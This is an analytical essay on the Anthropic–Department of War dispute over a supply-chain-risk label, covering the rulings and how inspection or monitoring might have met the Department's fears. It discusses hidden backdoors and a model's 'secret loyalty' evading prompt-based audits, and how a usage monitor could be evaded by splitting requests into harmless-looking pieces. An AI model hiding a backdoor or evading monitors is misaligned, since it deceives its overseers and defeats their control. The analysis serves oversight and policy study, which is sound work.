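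The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts, because a developer can have complete control over how it trains its next model without having any control over one it has already delivered. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts differed much more about why the government acted. Lin found that it retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit held that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential. The appeals court also held that the Department gave Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

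Both rulings have a weak point as accounts of what a deployer should worry about. Lin reasoned that later versions of Claude posed no emergency because the Department decides when to deploy them. But a military that has built its work around Claude would find it hard to keep refusing upgrades. Thayer (2026) made a similar objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Department in the other case, wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

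The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning has the opposite weakness, because it applies to almost every developer. Any company that trains a language model shapes its behaviour, and most train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions would also apply to any model that replaced Claude.

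### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. She did not think Congress meant the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

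Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions matters for transparency because, if suppliers face the same penalty whether they disclose or conceal their models' limits, they have a reason to say less about how they train their models. That would make it harder for the Department to learn in advance what a model will refuse to do.

Other critics focused on the legal reasoning and its effect on business. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

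On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, so the Department's supply chain is still closed to Claude despite Anthropic's victory in California.

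### Which fears could inspection have settled?

An inspection can support a promise if the disclosed material is complete, a reader can tell what it does, it is what the deployed system runs, it stays in place, and nobody can break the promise by other means. The Department's fears concerned different conditions, so no single remedy would have addressed them all.

The fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation was the easiest to settle. The Department and its cloud providers could read the serving code to look for any connection to Anthropic, run Claude on a network with no link to the outside, and regularly compare the hash of the weights with that of the version they had tested. Attestation would have let the Department check which software was loaded on machines controlled by a cloud company. None of these checks depends on Anthropic's honesty. They would mostly have confirmed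 Anthropic's undisputed account that the deployed model already did not change and that Anthropic could not access it.

Escrow would have added little protection against a shutdown, because the Department's suppliers already had a working copy of the model. A licence to keep using that copy during a dispute would have helped the Department more. The Department would also have had to refuse sealed weights that need a key from Anthropic's server each time the model starts, because Anthropic could then have shut the model down by withholding the key, as the Department feared.

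Testing before deployment is a good way to find open refusals like those at the public health agency. Suppose a new version refuses one in 200 of the requests that intelligence analysts typically make. If the Department tries 600 such requests, it has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal, and could then reject the version or ask Anthropic to retrain it. How well this works depends on which requests the Department tries, and a war may lead analysts to make requests that nobody thought to test.

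Hidden backdoors are much harder to rule out. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. That was a sensible way to decide a lawsuit, but it does not show that the tests would find one. The tests relied on prompts, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors using prompts detected a model's secret loyalty only if they already knew whom it favoured.

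Searching the training data worked better in that experiment. The Department could have asked for inspectors with security clearances to examine Claude Gov's weights, training data and training records at Anthropic's offices. This would have reduced the risk but not eliminated it, because a skilled developer may be able to hide a backdoor from any inspector. That risk remains with every supplier of a closed model. If the Department replaces Claude with another model that it cannot examine, it gains only a supplier that it trusts more.

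The government's stated fear of sabotage is also hard to reconcile with its demand that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term. Its lawyers said that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model", regardless of the Department's contractual rights. If so, signing the term would not have made Claude any safer, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the threatened designation if Anthropic signed. A customer worried mainly about sabotage would have gained more by demanding an inspection. The Department's demand makes more sense if its main concern was the contract term, which is also how the D.C. Circuit explained the exclusion.

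Inspection could not cover models that Anthropic had not yet trained. The Department could have limited its exposure to them with a contract that gave it early access to each successor, set a maximum refusal rate on an agreed set of tasks, and let it keep the old version if the new one failed. The right to keep the old version would have been more valuable with a second supplier ready, because the Department would not have had to choose between an unsuitable new model and an outdated one. Anthropic would still have decided what to train, so such a contract could only have given the Department ways to respond.

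Inspecting Claude could not have settled the argument over the two restrictions themselves, because both sides knew exactly what the restrictions said. Publishing all of Claude's weights and code would not have changed Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons or the Department's objection to a company limiting its lawful choices.

Anthropic feared misuse, so it could also have asked for inspection of the Department's use of Claude. Claude Gov's monitor already produced risk scores. The two sides could have agreed on the monitor's code, used attestation to show that this code was running, and sent the scores to an independent inspector with a security clearance. Anthropic would have learned only whether the inspector had found a violation, and the Department would have kept its prompts secret.

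Such a monitor would make many mistakes. A request to match names against phone records looks much the same whether the people are foreign agents or Americans whom the government has no reason to suspect. An agency could also ask Claude for harmless-looking pieces of software and assemble them into a surveillance system where the monitor would not detect it. The Northern District of California ruling mentions that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's models. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

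A monitor that could block requests would have protected Anthropic's restrictions better, but it would also have been much closer to the veto that Hegseth had refused to accept. One that only reported violations afterwards would have left commanders free to act but made violations more likely to be discovered. The contract would then have needed to specify what the Department would lose if the inspector found a breach.
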